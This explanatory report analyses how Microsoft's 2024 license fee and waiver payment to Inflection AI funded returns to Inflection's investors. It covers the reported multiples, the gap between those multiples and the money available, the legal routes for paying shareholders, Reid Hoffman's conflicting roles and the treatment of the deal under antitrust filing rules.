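# How Microsoft's 2024 licensing fee paid back Inflection AI's investors

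## How Inflection was funded and what Microsoft agreed to pay

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost the entire staff of Inflection AI, a California startup that made a chatbot, and agreed to pay the company about $650 million. Microsoft did not buy Inflection, which carried on as a separate business under a new chief executive. A person briefed on the arrangement told The Information, the technology news site that first reported the sum, that Inflection used the money to help give its investors a modest return.

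Nearly every dollar figure for the deal comes from unnamed people or from one internal document that a reporter saw. Two official texts confirm the deal's structure but not its price. Microsoft told shareholders in its 2024 *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting* that it had obtained a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property that March, but it left out the price. A non-exclusive license leaves the owner free to keep using the property and to license it to others. The fullest official account of the agreements is *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a merger decision in which Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) described each agreement but redacted the sums.

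### Inflection before the deal

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022 to make AI products for consumers. Suleyman, the chief executive, had co-founded DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Simonyan, an AI researcher, became chief scientist, and Hoffman joined the board. Hoffman had co-founded the networking site LinkedIn and sold it to Microsoft in 2016 for $26.2 billion, and had sat on Microsoft's board since 2017, as Reuters' *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to step down from Microsoft's board* (2026) reports. He was also a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that backed Inflection from the start.

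Inflection's product was Pi, a free chatbot designed as a supportive companion and released in May 2023. By March 2024 the company had about 70 employees and said more than a million people used Pi each day. That was a small audience compared with other chatbots. In the CMA's web-traffic data for Britain, Pi ranked tenth of 14 chatbots in February 2024.

Microsoft told the CMA it believed that Inflection had not yet monetised its products, and that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for developing new models because Pi had so few users. Inflection had taken only preliminary steps towards selling its models to businesses. Its founders Hoffman and Suleyman had met in the fall of 2023 to discuss the startup's uncertain future, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inside Startup Inflection AI’s 2024 Decision to Join Microsoft* (2025).

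### The two funding rounds

Investors in a startup normally receive equity, meaning shares in the company. The simplest measure of how they fare is the return multiple, the money paid back divided by the money invested, so that a multiple of 1.5x means $1.50 for each dollar put in. (The multiples reported for Inflection were 1.5x for the first round and 1.1x for the second.)

Inflection raised $225 million in its first round, according to a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that May. The company described the money as an equity investment but did not name the investors. It named them a year later in a press release about its next financing (Inflection AI, 2023). They included Greylock, Microsoft, Hoffman, and the investment firms Dragoneer and Horizons Ventures. Bill Gates, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the musician will.i.am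 and Demis Hassabis, Suleyman's co-founder at DeepMind, also invested.

Inflection announced its $1.3 billion second round on 29 June 2023, bringing the total raised to $1.525 billion. The $4 billion valuation usually quoted alongside it comes from one unnamed person cited in BNN Bloomberg's *Inflection AI raises $1.3 billion from Reid Hoffman, Bill Gates and Nvidia*, not from the press release.

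Microsoft invested in both rounds, but accounts differ on how large its role was in the second. Inflection's release listed Microsoft first among the lead investors, ahead of Hoffman, Gates, Schmidt and the chipmaker Nvidia. BNN Bloomberg named the same lead investors except Microsoft. The Information later reported, in a passage quoted in *This is Expensive Coffee* by the technology writer Siegler, that the "vast majority" of the funding across the two rounds came from investors other than Microsoft. These accounts are compatible if Microsoft helped lead the round with a fairly small contribution, but none gives the amount.

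Hu and Varghese, in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*, describe the $1.3 billion round as a mix of cash and cloud credit, but do not give the split. An investor who contributes cloud credit receives shares in exchange for letting the startup run its software in a data center, up to an agreed value, without paying the bill. Siegler guessed that much of Microsoft's contribution was credit, and that Nvidia might have struck a similar deal over chips. The split affects any later repayment, because unspent computing time is harder to return to investors than unspent cash.

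Inflection planned to put its resources into computing. It was working with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave to build a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 processors, which it called the largest AI cluster in the world.

### The sequence of March 2024

Robison (2024), in *Why Microsoft’s surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection*, relays a report that Microsoft had apparently been talking with Suleyman for months before the announcement. The CMA blacked out the dates of the negotiations in the body of its decision, but the footnotes cite enough dated documents to reconstruct the last three weeks.

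| Date in 2024 | Event or document |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Letter of intent |
| 12 March | Papers for Microsoft's board |
| 13 March | Inflection board document |
| 18 March | Execution of at least one agreement |
| 19 March | Public announcement |

The CMA cites the letter of intent, a preliminary record of what the parties meant to agree, for a commitment that Microsoft and Inflection made to keep the team together, but it redacted what they promised. The papers of 12 March covered the deal's value to Microsoft and the terms of the waiver. Another Microsoft document from that day, a week before the public heard of the deal, gave the total that the company expected to pay.

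Hoffman was then a director of both Microsoft and Inflection. Microsoft told its shareholders that he took no part in the parts of board meetings where directors reviewed and approved the transaction. It also disclosed that two investors connected with him, Reprogrammed Interchange LLC and entities affiliated with Greylock, each held less than 10% of Inflection's equity.

The document executed on 18 March is probably the transition services agreement, because the CMA cites it when discussing the support that former staff would give Inflection. The CMA withheld the signing date of the agreements as a group. They may all date from 18 March, which would fit an announcement the next morning.

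Microsoft's announcement included no prices. Robison noted that day that Microsoft called the news an "organizational update" and wrote that "several members" of Inflection's team would join along with the two founders. Bass (2024) immediately reported in *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind’s co-founder* that Microsoft was in fact hiring most of the staff. Hoffman wrote on LinkedIn that all of Inflection's investors would have "a good outcome", but did not say where the money would come from.

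The Information reported the $650 million figure two days later, on 21 March. Reuters and Bloomberg soon reported the same total, each citing one unnamed person. The three outlets may have had the same source, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the figure than it seems.

### What Microsoft offered and paid for

The deal consisted of job offers to Inflection's staff and four agreements with the company, which covered a license, a waiver, a line of credit and transition services.

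Microsoft made offers to all of Inflection's employees, and to one person who had an offer from Inflection but had not yet started. It told the CMA that no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted, and that some people stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere. The great majority moved to Microsoft. Suleyman became chief executive of a new consumer division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist. The CMA withheld the number of people and the combined value of the offers.

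The license fee made up nearly all of the money that went to Inflection. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* put the fee at $620 million, citing one person, and The Information gave the same amount. The best support is Fast Company's *Microsoft’s Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion*, which states that both companies confirmed the figure. It also notes that both declined to comment on the record, so the confirmation probably came from people who did not want to be named.

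Sources differ on how broad the rights bought by the fee were. Fast Company described a right to sell access to Inflection's model through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, over several years. The CMA described a broader license to all of Inflection's existing intellectual property relevant to developing AI models and chatbots, which Microsoft could use in a range of ways. Inflection kept ownership of its intellectual property.

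Under the waiver, Inflection and its equity holders (everyone who owned shares, including employees and founders) gave up any claims against Microsoft over the recruitment of the staff. The CMA found that the waiver was a precondition for the job offers, so Microsoft was protected from lawsuits before it hired anyone. The Information and Bloomberg reported that the waiver was priced at about $30 million. Fast Company, which had seen an internal document, reported $33 million, for a total of $653 million instead of $650 million. The difference could be rounding, since The Information and Bloomberg both gave approximate figures. Hu and Varghese add that Microsoft was to pay the roughly $650 million in cash.

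Microsoft had already agreed to give Inflection a line of credit before the deal. In March 2024 it lifted restrictions on how Inflection could use the loan and increased the balance available, according to the CMA, which withheld the size of the increase. The Information's source described a renegotiated $140 million line, meant to help Inflection finance its operations and pay for Microsoft services. Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech* repeats the figure but doesn't make clear whether it was the new limit or the old one.

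Press reports left the loan out of the $650 million, with good reason, since a loan has to be repaid. The CMA included it in its total for the deal, which it took from one of Microsoft's documents. That total covers the consideration, a legal term for everything of value that a buyer gives in a transaction. If Microsoft counted the loan at a full $140 million, the redacted total would be close to $790 million, but this is an inference from press figures, and neither company has published the number.

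Under the transition services agreement, Microsoft agreed to dedicate a team of the people it had just hired to giving Inflection engineering and technical support for a limited period. So few of Inflection's old workforce remained that it needed its former employees' help to keep operating. Neither the CMA nor the press reports give a separate price for this support.

The CMA found that Microsoft also acquired access to computing clusters, but it did not include them in its list of the agreements or give a price for them. Siegler pointed out that 22,000 H100 processors at about $30,000 each would cost $660 million, very near the reported total, and wondered whether this was a coincidence. It probably was, because Bloomberg reported that Inflection was trying to shed computing capacity after the deal and wanted a partial refund from CoreWeave, which suggests that Inflection rented its processors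 rather than owned them.

### The estimate of more than $1 billion

A person with direct knowledge of the deal told Fast Company that it was likely worth more than $1 billion to Microsoft. This estimate includes the $653 million for the license fee and the waiver, plus pay for the executives and employees Microsoft hired. That pay would be at least $347 million, although neither company disclosed what the new staff would earn.

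Of the billion, Inflection received about $650 million, which it could use to repay investors. Microsoft owed the rest to its own new employees as compensation, and none of that money passed through Inflection.

A Microsoft source told Fast Company that the company had based Suleyman's pay package partly on the market rate for someone of his standing and on his future performance, but also on how much Inflection equity he owned. By that account, Microsoft considered a founder's shares when it set his pay, even though it was not buying the company. He was to receive the package as salary, bonuses and Microsoft stock vesting over ten years.

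## Who was repaid, how much, and whether the sums add up

Press reports put returns at 1.5 times the original investment for Inflection's first-round investors and 1.1 times for its second-round investors. Applying those multiples to everything the company had raised gives about $1.77 billion, more than two and a half times what Microsoft agreed to pay. Some reports named Inflection's unspent cash as another source of money, but none gave the amount. The one internal document that a reporter has described points to a much smaller payout of $380 million.

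### The reported terms

In its first story on the payout, The Information cited a person briefed on the arrangement, who said Inflection had promised investors all of their money back "and more" as a result of the license. In its next story, it cited a person involved in the deal for how much each round would get. In the passage Siegler quotes, first-round investors "will receive" 1.5 times their investment, and second-round investors 1.1 times.

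A source with knowledge of the deal gave Fast Company the same two multiples and said Inflection had guaranteed them. The source may have been the same person, so this may not be independent support.

Hu and Varghese reported for Reuters that Inflection was using the license fee to pay Greylock, Dragoneer and "some other investors" 1.5 times what they had invested. They did not mention a 1.1x group. Their report is compatible with the others, because Greylock and Dragoneer both invested in the first round, but "some" does not make clear whether all investors were to be paid from the fee. Bloomberg reported, without giving a multiple, that the deal would make investors whole with a modest return. At 1.5x and 1.1x, investors in the two rounds would together receive about 1.16 times what they had invested, which fits that description.

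Hoffman was the only named person to promise investors anything in public. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Robison, he promised them "a good outcome" and anticipated "good future upside", but gave no figures.

All of these accounts date from the days around the deal and describe what Inflection had promised or was starting to pay. No known later account gives the sums investors received. The journalist Gary Rivlin recounts the staff's move to Microsoft at length in *AI Valley* (2025). Lessonist's summary of the book, *AI Valley by Gary Rivlin* (2025), includes the $620 million license fee but no figure for the payout.

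### Which investors were due money

The press individually named only Greylock and Dragoneer as recipients. For the other investors, the evidence is a return multiple that applied to a whole funding round.

| Investor | Round | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|
| Greylock, Dragoneer | First | 1.5x, with both firms named |
| Horizons Ventures, will.i.am, Demis Hassabis | First | 1.5x for the round as a whole |
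| Microsoft, Reid Hoffman, Bill Gates, Eric Schmidt | Both | 1.5x and 1.1x for the rounds as a whole |
| Nvidia | Second | 1.1x for the round as a whole |

VentureBeat's *Inflection AI sets off fireworks with $1.3 billion funding* noted that Nvidia was the only new investor among the leaders of the second round, so the other four had invested in both. If the reported terms applied to everyone, these four were due 1.5x their first-round investment and 1.1x their second-round investment.

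According to Lessonist, Greylock invested $100 million in the first round, at a company valuation of $1 billion, and Hoffman personally invested $40 million. At 1.5x, Greylock would receive $150 million and Hoffman $60 million, together 62% of the total due to first-round investors. These payments are inferred, and the stakes come from a third party's summary of a book. The Greylock figure fits Microsoft's disclosure that entities affiliated with the firm held less than 10% of Inflection's equity. A $100 million stake would have been about 10% of the company in 2022, and the second round would have diluted it to roughly 7%.

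Microsoft may have received some of its own money back. It had invested in both rounds, and no outlet reported that the terms excluded it. For every $100 million Microsoft put into the second round, a 1.1x payout would return $110 million and lower the net cost of the deal by that amount. It is unknown how much Microsoft invested or whether it took any payment.

### The arithmetic

The table applies the reported multiples to the full amount raised in each round.

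| | Invested ($ million) | Multiple | Due ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 225 | 1.5x | 337.5 |
| Second round | 1,300 | 1.1x | 1,430 |
| Both rounds | 1,525 | 1.16x | 1,767.5 |
| Microsoft's payment | | | 650 |
| Shortfall | | | 1,117.5 |

Microsoft's payment covers the first round. If Inflection kept none of the money to run its business, $312.5 million would be left for the second round, or 24 cents for each dollar invested.

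The internal document that Fast Company saw makes the sums harder to reconcile. According to it, Inflection expected to pay $380 million to buy back existing shareholders' equity, at $1.50 for every dollar. That is only $42.5 million more than the first round was due. At 1.1x, the difference would repay about $39 million of second-round money, or 3% of the round.

The $1.50 rate can't have applied to all shareholders, since repaying both rounds at 1.5x would cost almost $2.29 billion. At that rate, $380 million would repay about $253 million of investment, slightly more than the first round raised. The document probably described a payment to first-round investors and a small group of others, perhaps including employees with shares. This is inferred from the numbers, because Fast Company did not say who was in the group.

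### Possible explanations for the shortfall

Unspent cash has the most support in the reporting as the other source of the investors' return. The Information wrote that Inflection probably hadn't spent much of its second funding round and could use that cash to give investors a return. Its second story also said the license fee would "help provide" the return, which implies some of the money would come from elsewhere. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, a news summary from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, says Inflection would combine its gains from the deal with cash on hand.

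Inflection, however, would have needed about $1.12 billion in the bank, or 73% of all it had ever raised, to close the gap from savings alone. It had closed the second round nine months earlier and had since been building a very large computing cluster. Siegler thought the company still had a good deal of money, but noted that it seemed to be spending heavily and was reportedly seeking more funding. According to Lessonist, Suleyman and Hoffman had concluded they would need another $6 billion to $8 billion to stay competitive. That estimate reflects what they expected to spend, so it is weak evidence of how much was left in March 2024.

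The cloud credit in the second round would reduce the cash that Inflection had to find. Investors who had contributed credit would get back their unused credit instead of a check, though this is an inference. The columnist Parmy Olson raised this possibility in *AI Assembly Line Ends With Microsoft, Google, Meta* (Advisor Perspectives, 2024), suggesting that Inflection might have run through its money if much of it was credit, and that the credits could now "flow back to Microsoft".

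Credit alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Microsoft's $650 million would cover all the cash due only if about $1.02 billion of the second round, or 78%, was credit that Inflection did not need to repay in cash. But The Information reported that the vast majority of the funding came from investors other than Microsoft. Gates, Schmidt and Hoffman had no obvious way to contribute computing time instead of cash. Nvidia would have had to contribute a very large amount in chips or services, and no outlet reported that it did.

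A combination of cash and credit is more plausible. The actual split is not public, but suppose, as an illustration, that half of the second round was credit and Inflection released the investors from it. Inflection would then have owed $1.05 billion in cash, about $400 million more than Microsoft paid. It could have covered the difference if it still had 46% of the cash it had raised.

Inflection may also have recovered money from its computing contracts. It sought a partial refund from CoreWeave, but the size of the refund and whether CoreWeave granted it are unknown. Bloomberg presented the refund as a way to cut costs while Inflection changed its business, and did not connect it to the payout. Microsoft also acquired access to computing clusters. If it took over capacity that Inflection had committed to pay for, Inflection could have used the savings to repay its investors.

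Some investors may not have taken cash, which would fit the $380 million figure because Inflection could then pay the first round in full and very little to the second. Microsoft would be an obvious candidate, since any money it received would partly be its own license fee. But The Information's source said second-round investors would receive 1.1 times their investment, and Fast Company's source called that return guaranteed. Large investors would therefore have had to give up a promised payment, and no outlet reported that any did.

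Finally, Inflection may have planned to pay in stages, with the $380 million as the first installment. Fast Company described the license as covering several years but did not say that Microsoft would spread out the fee, and Reuters described the payment only as cash. Inflection could have met a 1.1x guarantee partly from later revenue. No outlet reported a schedule, so this explanation is the most speculative.

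The most likely explanation combines several of these. Microsoft's fee would have repaid the first-round investors, while second-round investors would have got back mainly their own unspent cash and unused credit, topped up from what remained of the fee. If so, the fee financed most of the investors' profit, but much of the second round's 1.1x return was money Inflection had never spent.

### Whether investors kept their shares

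The reports conflict on whether investors gave up their equity in return for the money. Maginative, summarizing The Information, wrote that Inflection would pay investors more than they had put in and let them keep their equity. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* also reports that they would keep it. Fast Company described the $380 million as money for buying back equity, which would normally mean that investors handed over their shares.

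The 1.5x and 1.1x returns were final if investors sold all their shares, but a minimum if they kept them, because any later success at Inflection would add to them. By canceling shares, a buyback would also have increased the percentage held by everyone who kept theirs, so founders and employees could have ended up owning most of the company.

The evidence leans towards investors keeping at least some shares. Hoffman's "future upside" would mean little to people who had sold everything. Fast Company itself said the new Inflection offered "far less upside" than the original, which also matters only to people who still own shares. Both versions could be true if Inflection bought back only some shares or bought out only some holders, but no outlet reported either.

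### What a retained share has been worth

Anyone who kept shares owned part of a much smaller company. Sean White, a former head of research and development at Mozilla, replaced Suleyman as chief executive and turned Inflection towards business customers. On the day of the deal, Robison said the company's technology seemed likely to lose value without the people who had built it.

White described the result about a year later in a Tech Brew interview, *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year*. Inflection had opened its models to outside developers, and he said hundreds of people were paying to use them. It was also selling versions that customers could run on their own computers, which suits regulated firms that can't let data leave their networks. One customer, which he didn't name, was using the system for wealth management. Inflection had also bought two small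 companies, BoostKPI and Jelled.ai, to add tools for data analysis and for office systems such as email, and had partnered with the automation company UiPath.

The acquisitions suggest that Inflection did not give investors all its money, although White gave no prices and the company may have paid in shares. He said Inflection was still producing new models but would not compete with firms building systems of 500,000 or a million processors. That was a large retreat from 2023, when Inflection claimed to be building the world's largest AI cluster.

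Pi stayed online but remained a minor product. Two years after its launch, Tom's Guide's *I just tried the emotionally intelligent chatbot* said it "never really took off". As of June 2026, Komo's company directory entry *Inflection AI* listed no funding round after the Microsoft license. This is weak evidence because a directory can easily miss a private financing, but no newer valuation is known either. Without a new round or a sale of the company, a retained share has no market price.

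If the $4 billion valuation included the new money, second-round investors owned 32.5% of Inflection. Assuming their shares carried no special rights and their ownership did not change later, each $100 million of company value would add roughly 0.025x to their return. Inflection would have to be worth roughly $400 million for their shares to lift the multiple from 1.1x to 1.2x.

### How the returns compare

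Second-round investors had bought at a $4 billion valuation, so 1.1x gave them slightly more than their shares had been worth on paper. First-round investors had bought at a $1 billion valuation, according to Lessonist. If both valuations included the money raised in the round, the second round increased the paper value of the first-round shares to about 2.7 times their cost, or $607.5 million. A payout of $337.5 million therefore gave first-round investors a profit, but it was a little over half of their shares' paper value nine months earlier.

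The returns look better as annual rates, because investors had held their shares for a short time. SiliconANGLE reported the first round on 13 May 2022, and Inflection announced the second on 29 June 2023. From those dates to 21 March 2024, when the multiples became public, a 1.5x return is about 24% a year and a 1.1x return is about 14%.

Both rates hold only if investors were paid in full at once, in cash. If the money had arrived at the end of 2024, the annual returns would have been about 17% and 6.5%. The rates don't measure the return for any investor who got back unused credit instead of cash.

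The founders and employees had the most to lose from the fall in value. On the same assumptions about the valuations, shares outside the two funding rounds were worth about $2.1 billion on paper in June 2023, and much of that would have belonged to founders and staff. The reported multiples are based on money invested, so they do not apply to those holdings. Suleyman's equity reportedly counted towards his pay at Microsoft, but no similar account exists for the rest of the staff. Some of the $380 million may have gone to employees, but no known report gives an amount that Inflection paid any of them for their shares.

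## Why the money took the form of a license fee and a waiver

When a startup's staff leave together for a large company, its investors keep their shares, but the shares lose most of their value. The investors can do little to stop the staff from leaving, especially in California, where non-compete agreements are generally void, but they can sue. The license fee gave Inflection money to repay its investors, and under the waiver they gave up claims against Microsoft over the hiring.

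In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer pays shareholders directly for their shares. Microsoft bought no shares, so it paid Inflection, which then had to find a lawful way to pass the money on to its shareholders.

### The claims investors could have made

In a license-and-hire deal, a large company licenses a startup's technology and hires its staff without buying its shares. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) argues that the license buys off claims that investors might bring against the startup's board and founders. A board that has sold a license can defend the deal as a genuine commercial transaction, and the investors get at least some money.

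Directors owe a company and its shareholders fiduciary duties, so they must act with care and put the company's interests ahead of their own. Inflection's investors could have argued that the board let the team go for too little. Suleyman faced the greatest legal risk because he was running Inflection while discussing a senior job for himself at Microsoft. Investors might also have accused the founders of recruiting colleagues for Microsoft while still on Inflection's payroll.

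Microsoft could have faced claims that it knowingly helped the founders breach their duties, or that its new employees were using Inflection's trade secrets. No investor is publicly known to have threatened a suit, and a court might have rejected all these claims. But a lawsuit could have made the negotiations public and delayed the new team's work.

Some of these claims would have belonged to Inflection itself. If directors or outsiders damage a company, the company is legally the injured party, even when a shareholder sues on its behalf. This probably explains why Microsoft wanted signatures from both Inflection and its equity holders. If only the investors had signed, Inflection could still have sued Microsoft under its new management.

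### What the waiver covered

The waiver was a condition of the job offers and, according to the CMA, of the associated agreements, which included the license. An investor who refused to sign could therefore have endangered the fee that helped fund the payout. The CMA did not publish how many equity holders had to sign.

The CMA's published description of the waiver mentions only claims against Microsoft. Hutchinson writes more broadly that investors gave up their right to sue, but the CMA's description does not show that they released Inflection's directors or founders. Inflection made a further commitment in the same agreement, but the CMA redacted that commitment. Without a separate release, the directors' main protection would have been that investors who had made a profit had little reason to sue and few losses to claim.

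Such waivers are older than the AI deals. Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein (2025), in *No Exit*, describe the classic "acquihire", in which a technology company took over a struggling startup mainly for its engineers. The buyer paid the startup's shareholders for a promise not to sue, some of the startup's assets, its equity, or a mix of these. It separately paid the engineers, who earned the money over time by staying. Broughman and his co-authors treat the license fee in the newer deals as the first payment and the pay at the new employer as the second. The newer deals, which combine a license with a waiver, are called "license and release" agreements, according to Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets*.

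### How a license fee can reach shareholders

Inflection has not published the legal route it used to pay its investors, and its state of incorporation is unconfirmed. Most venture-backed startups incorporate in Delaware, so the routes described here follow Delaware law.

The simplest way for a company to return money to its investors is a dividend. The board declares a payment on each share, and everyone keeps their shares. A company can generally pay dividends only from its surplus, which for a startup is roughly its assets minus its debts, or from recent profits. Founders and employees normally share in the payment, which makes a dividend an expensive way to repay investors.

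In a share repurchase, the company buys back shares at an agreed price. It can offer different prices to different groups, or buy only from investors, if the directors can justify the terms. To protect creditors, the law limits how much the company can spend on a repurchase, as it does with a dividend.

The third route is a liquidation preference. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to recover their investment before founders and employees receive anything. This right applies when the company closes or is sold, and the company's charter defines what counts as a sale. Standard charters count mergers and sales of nearly all the company's assets, and often exclusive licenses of those assets. Microsoft's license was non-exclusive and Inflection kept its intellectual property, so the deal probably did not count as a sale under standard terms.

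Hutchinson suggests that investors could close this gap by adding license-and-hire deals to the charter's definition of a sale. They could also demand the right to hold an auction when someone proposes such a deal, or a veto over it, because standard vetoes over a sale usually don't cover deals that are not formally acquisitions.

An imaginary startup with 100 shares illustrates how much the route matters. Early investors paid $20 million for 20 shares, later investors paid $80 million for another 20, and founders and employees own the remaining 60. The startup has no debts or other cash, and it receives a $120 million license fee that it can distribute tax-free. Its preferred shares entitle investors to either their original investment or an ordinary share of the proceeds, but not both.

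| Route | Early investors | Later investors | Founders and employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend of $1.2 million a share | $24 million (1.2x) | $24 million (0.3x) | $72 million |
| Repurchase from investors at 1.5x and 1.1x | $30 million | $88 million | Nothing, but they own the whole company, with $2 million left |
| Liquidation preference | $20 million (1x) | $80 million (1x) | $20 million |

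Later investors do badly under the dividend because they paid four times as much per share as the earlier investors. Only the repurchase gives both groups a profit, because the founders and employees receive no cash.

The multiples reported for Inflection look negotiated, since they fit neither an ordinary dividend nor a standard liquidation preference. On the reported valuations, a dividend that returned 1.1x to second-round investors would have returned almost 3x to first-round investors, who had paid much less per share. A standard preference would have returned 1x to both. Inflection could have produced the reported multiples by repurchasing shares at two prices or by making a special payment to each class of shares. The special payment would also fit the reports that investors kept their equity.

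In two later deals, startups passed money to their shareholders in different ways. Google paid Character.AI, another chatbot startup, $2.7 billion in 2024. Broughman and colleagues cite a report that the startup used the money to buy shares from investors and employees and to fund its operations. In 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired its chief executive. Scale was to distribute $12.8 billion of that to its shareholders as a dividend. Meta's deal is less comparable to Microsoft's because Meta bought shares.

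### Microsoft's reasons for buying a license

Microsoft told the CMA that it took the license so that former Inflection employees could use their know-how at Microsoft without the risk of litigation. An engineer who has spent two years developing a model remembers how it works and may reuse methods that legally belong to the old employer. A license makes that reuse lawful, while the waiver covers how Microsoft recruited the staff.

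An anonymous Microsoft source gave The Information a more specific explanation, in a passage quoted by Siegler. The source said Microsoft wanted protection from suits by Inflection's investors if the former Inflection staff did similar work at Microsoft, even if it never used Inflection's software. Microsoft later had a reason to present the license to the CMA as a legal precaution, because it was trying to show that it had not taken over a business. But the source spoke in March 2024, about four months before Microsoft made its argument to the CMA, which makes it less likely that Microsoft invented this purpose for the regulator.

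Microsoft also told the CMA why it had not bought all of Inflection. It had already built its own chatbot, Copilot, and said it had no interest in a second one, in Pi's users or in another trademark. The CMA found that internal documents supported this rationale "to an extent", but that some pointed to additional motives, which the CMA redacted.

Broughman and colleagues argue that large technology companies chose this kind of deal to get around merger review, and Hutchinson adds that it let them move faster. Neither article cites an internal Microsoft document to support this. The legal scholars infer it from the deals' structure and from how closely regulators were then watching acquisitions by large technology companies.

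### A license, a settlement or a purchase price

Microsoft may have bought something of commercial value with the fee. Press reports described a right to sell Inflection's models through Azure, and after the deal Inflection announced that its latest model would be available there. The model had scored fairly well against OpenAI's on standard tests. Hutchinson notes that a license is worth much less without the engineers who built the technology. Microsoft had hired those engineers, so the license was probably worth more to Microsoft than to anyone else.

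The $620 million fee is hard to justify by Azure sales. The CMA concluded that intellectual property in this field is unlikely to hold its value unless an expert team keeps developing it. Prospective business customers told the regulator that nothing about Inflection's offering stood out. A Microsoft source acknowledged that the company might never use the software, which suggests that Microsoft didn't buy it mainly for resale.

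The evidence for a legal settlement is more direct, since it comes from the waiver's terms and Microsoft's own explanation of the license. The prices are harder to explain, because the waiver dealt with lawsuits over the hiring and reportedly cost about $30 million, while the license cost about 20 times as much. One possible explanation is that the two payments have to be considered together. Investors had a reason to sign the waiver only if the whole deal gave them an acceptable return, and the license fee provided most of the money.

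Others see the deal as a disguised acquisition. The technology newsletter Stratechery described Microsoft as acquiring Inflection "in everything but name". Fridman (2026), in *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, quotes Broughman and colleagues' view that the license fee in such deals is really a way to pay off venture capitalists. On this view, Microsoft obtained the team and the technology, most of what made Inflection valuable, and the investors were paid as if they had sold their shares.

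Microsoft got less than a buyer would have, because Inflection kept Pi, its brand, its intellectual property and any unspent cash, and could license its models to others. The reported $650 million was about 16% of Inflection's $4 billion valuation from nine months earlier. Hutchinson observes that the people left behind in these deals generally receive far less than they would from a full acquisition.

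The fee can be read as both a settlement and a purchase. Microsoft needed the investors' cooperation to hire the team safely, and it could get that by paying them much as a buyer would. Commercial use of the models was probably a secondary benefit. No published document shows how the two companies arrived at $620 million, so Microsoft may have valued the technology more highly than outsiders did.

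Reputation may have mattered as well as law. Hutchinson draws on an older study of acquihires by the legal scholars John Coyle and Gregg Polsky to describe a Silicon Valley custom in which founders who leave for a large company make sure their investors feel fairly treated. The CMA's decision has a short passage headed "Inflection investors", which reports Microsoft's statement that Suleyman "wanted to" do something. The rest of the sentence is redacted, but the heading suggests that it concerned the investors.

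### Hoffman's position on both sides

Reid Hoffman had interests on both sides of the deal. As a Microsoft director, he owed a duty to a company that would benefit from a low price, but he stood to gain from a high one as a co-founder, director and investor at Inflection. He also stood to gain through Greylock, where he was a partner. Greylock had invested in Inflection, which started out inside the firm, Fortune (2023) reported.

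Microsoft told its shareholders that Hoffman might count as the beneficial owner of the Inflection shares held by Greylock and his investment vehicle, Reprogrammed Interchange. A beneficial owner is someone who controls or profits from shares held in another name. Microsoft's board still classed him as an independent director that year.

Under Microsoft's policy, its Audit Committee approves a transaction with a related party only if the terms are as favorable as those an unrelated company would offer. Microsoft's disclosure about Inflection does not include such a finding. In it, Microsoft reports that Hoffman stayed out of reviewing the deal, but only in formal meetings of its board and committees. It is not publicly known whether he stepped aside when Inflection's board considered the deal, and Inflection's investors could have questioned his loyalties just as easily.

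Three months before the deal, the corporate governance specialist Nell Minow told Fortune that such conflicts among venture capitalists on the boards of large technology companies were "unlikely to be mitigated with recusal from particular briefings or votes". She argued that AI affected every part of those companies' operations and strategy. Hoffman had left OpenAI's board in March 2023, citing potential conflicts with Greylock's AI investments and his role at Inflection, according to GeekWire, but he stayed on Microsoft's board.

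In a LinkedIn post that Robison quoted, Hoffman defended the deal's results for investors but did not address directors' duties or competition law.

Microsoft's shareholders showed little concern about Hoffman's interest in Inflection. After the company disclosed it, they re-elected him in December 2024 with 99.2% of the vote, according to a Microsoft filing. In June 2026 he decided not to stand again at that year's annual meeting. Microsoft said the decision did not result from any disagreement over its policies or operations, Reuters reported.

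## How competition authorities treated the payment

Competition authorities in the United States, Britain, the European Union and Germany looked at the deal, mainly to decide whether hiring a startup's staff and licensing its technology amounted to a merger. Germany was the only jurisdiction where the size of Microsoft's payment helped determine whether the authority could review the deal. No competition authority has published a decision that finds the repayment of Inflection's investors unlawful or gives their return multiples.

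### The American inquiry and the filing rules

Kiplinger's *Microsoft AI Startup Deal Investigated by FTC* relays a June 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust regulator, was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the deal to take control of Inflection without a full review. The inquiry therefore concerned the deal's structure rather than how Inflection used the money.

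Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, companies must notify both agencies of large acquisitions before completing them. They then wait, usually for 30 days, while the agencies decide whether to investigate further. RCPmag's *Microsoft Inflection Antitrust Concerns* (2024) compared the reported $650 million with that year's filing threshold of $119.5 million. The payment was more than five times the threshold, and the license fee would have exceeded it even without the waiver.

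The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires merger filings for certain purchases of assets, voting shares and controlling interests in unincorporated businesses, but not for hiring people, as WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) explains. The FTC office that handles filings has also long held that a non-exclusive license is not an asset, whatever its price, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026). On that view, Microsoft could have paid ten times as much for the license without filing, while buying Inflection's shares for $650 million would normally have required a filing.

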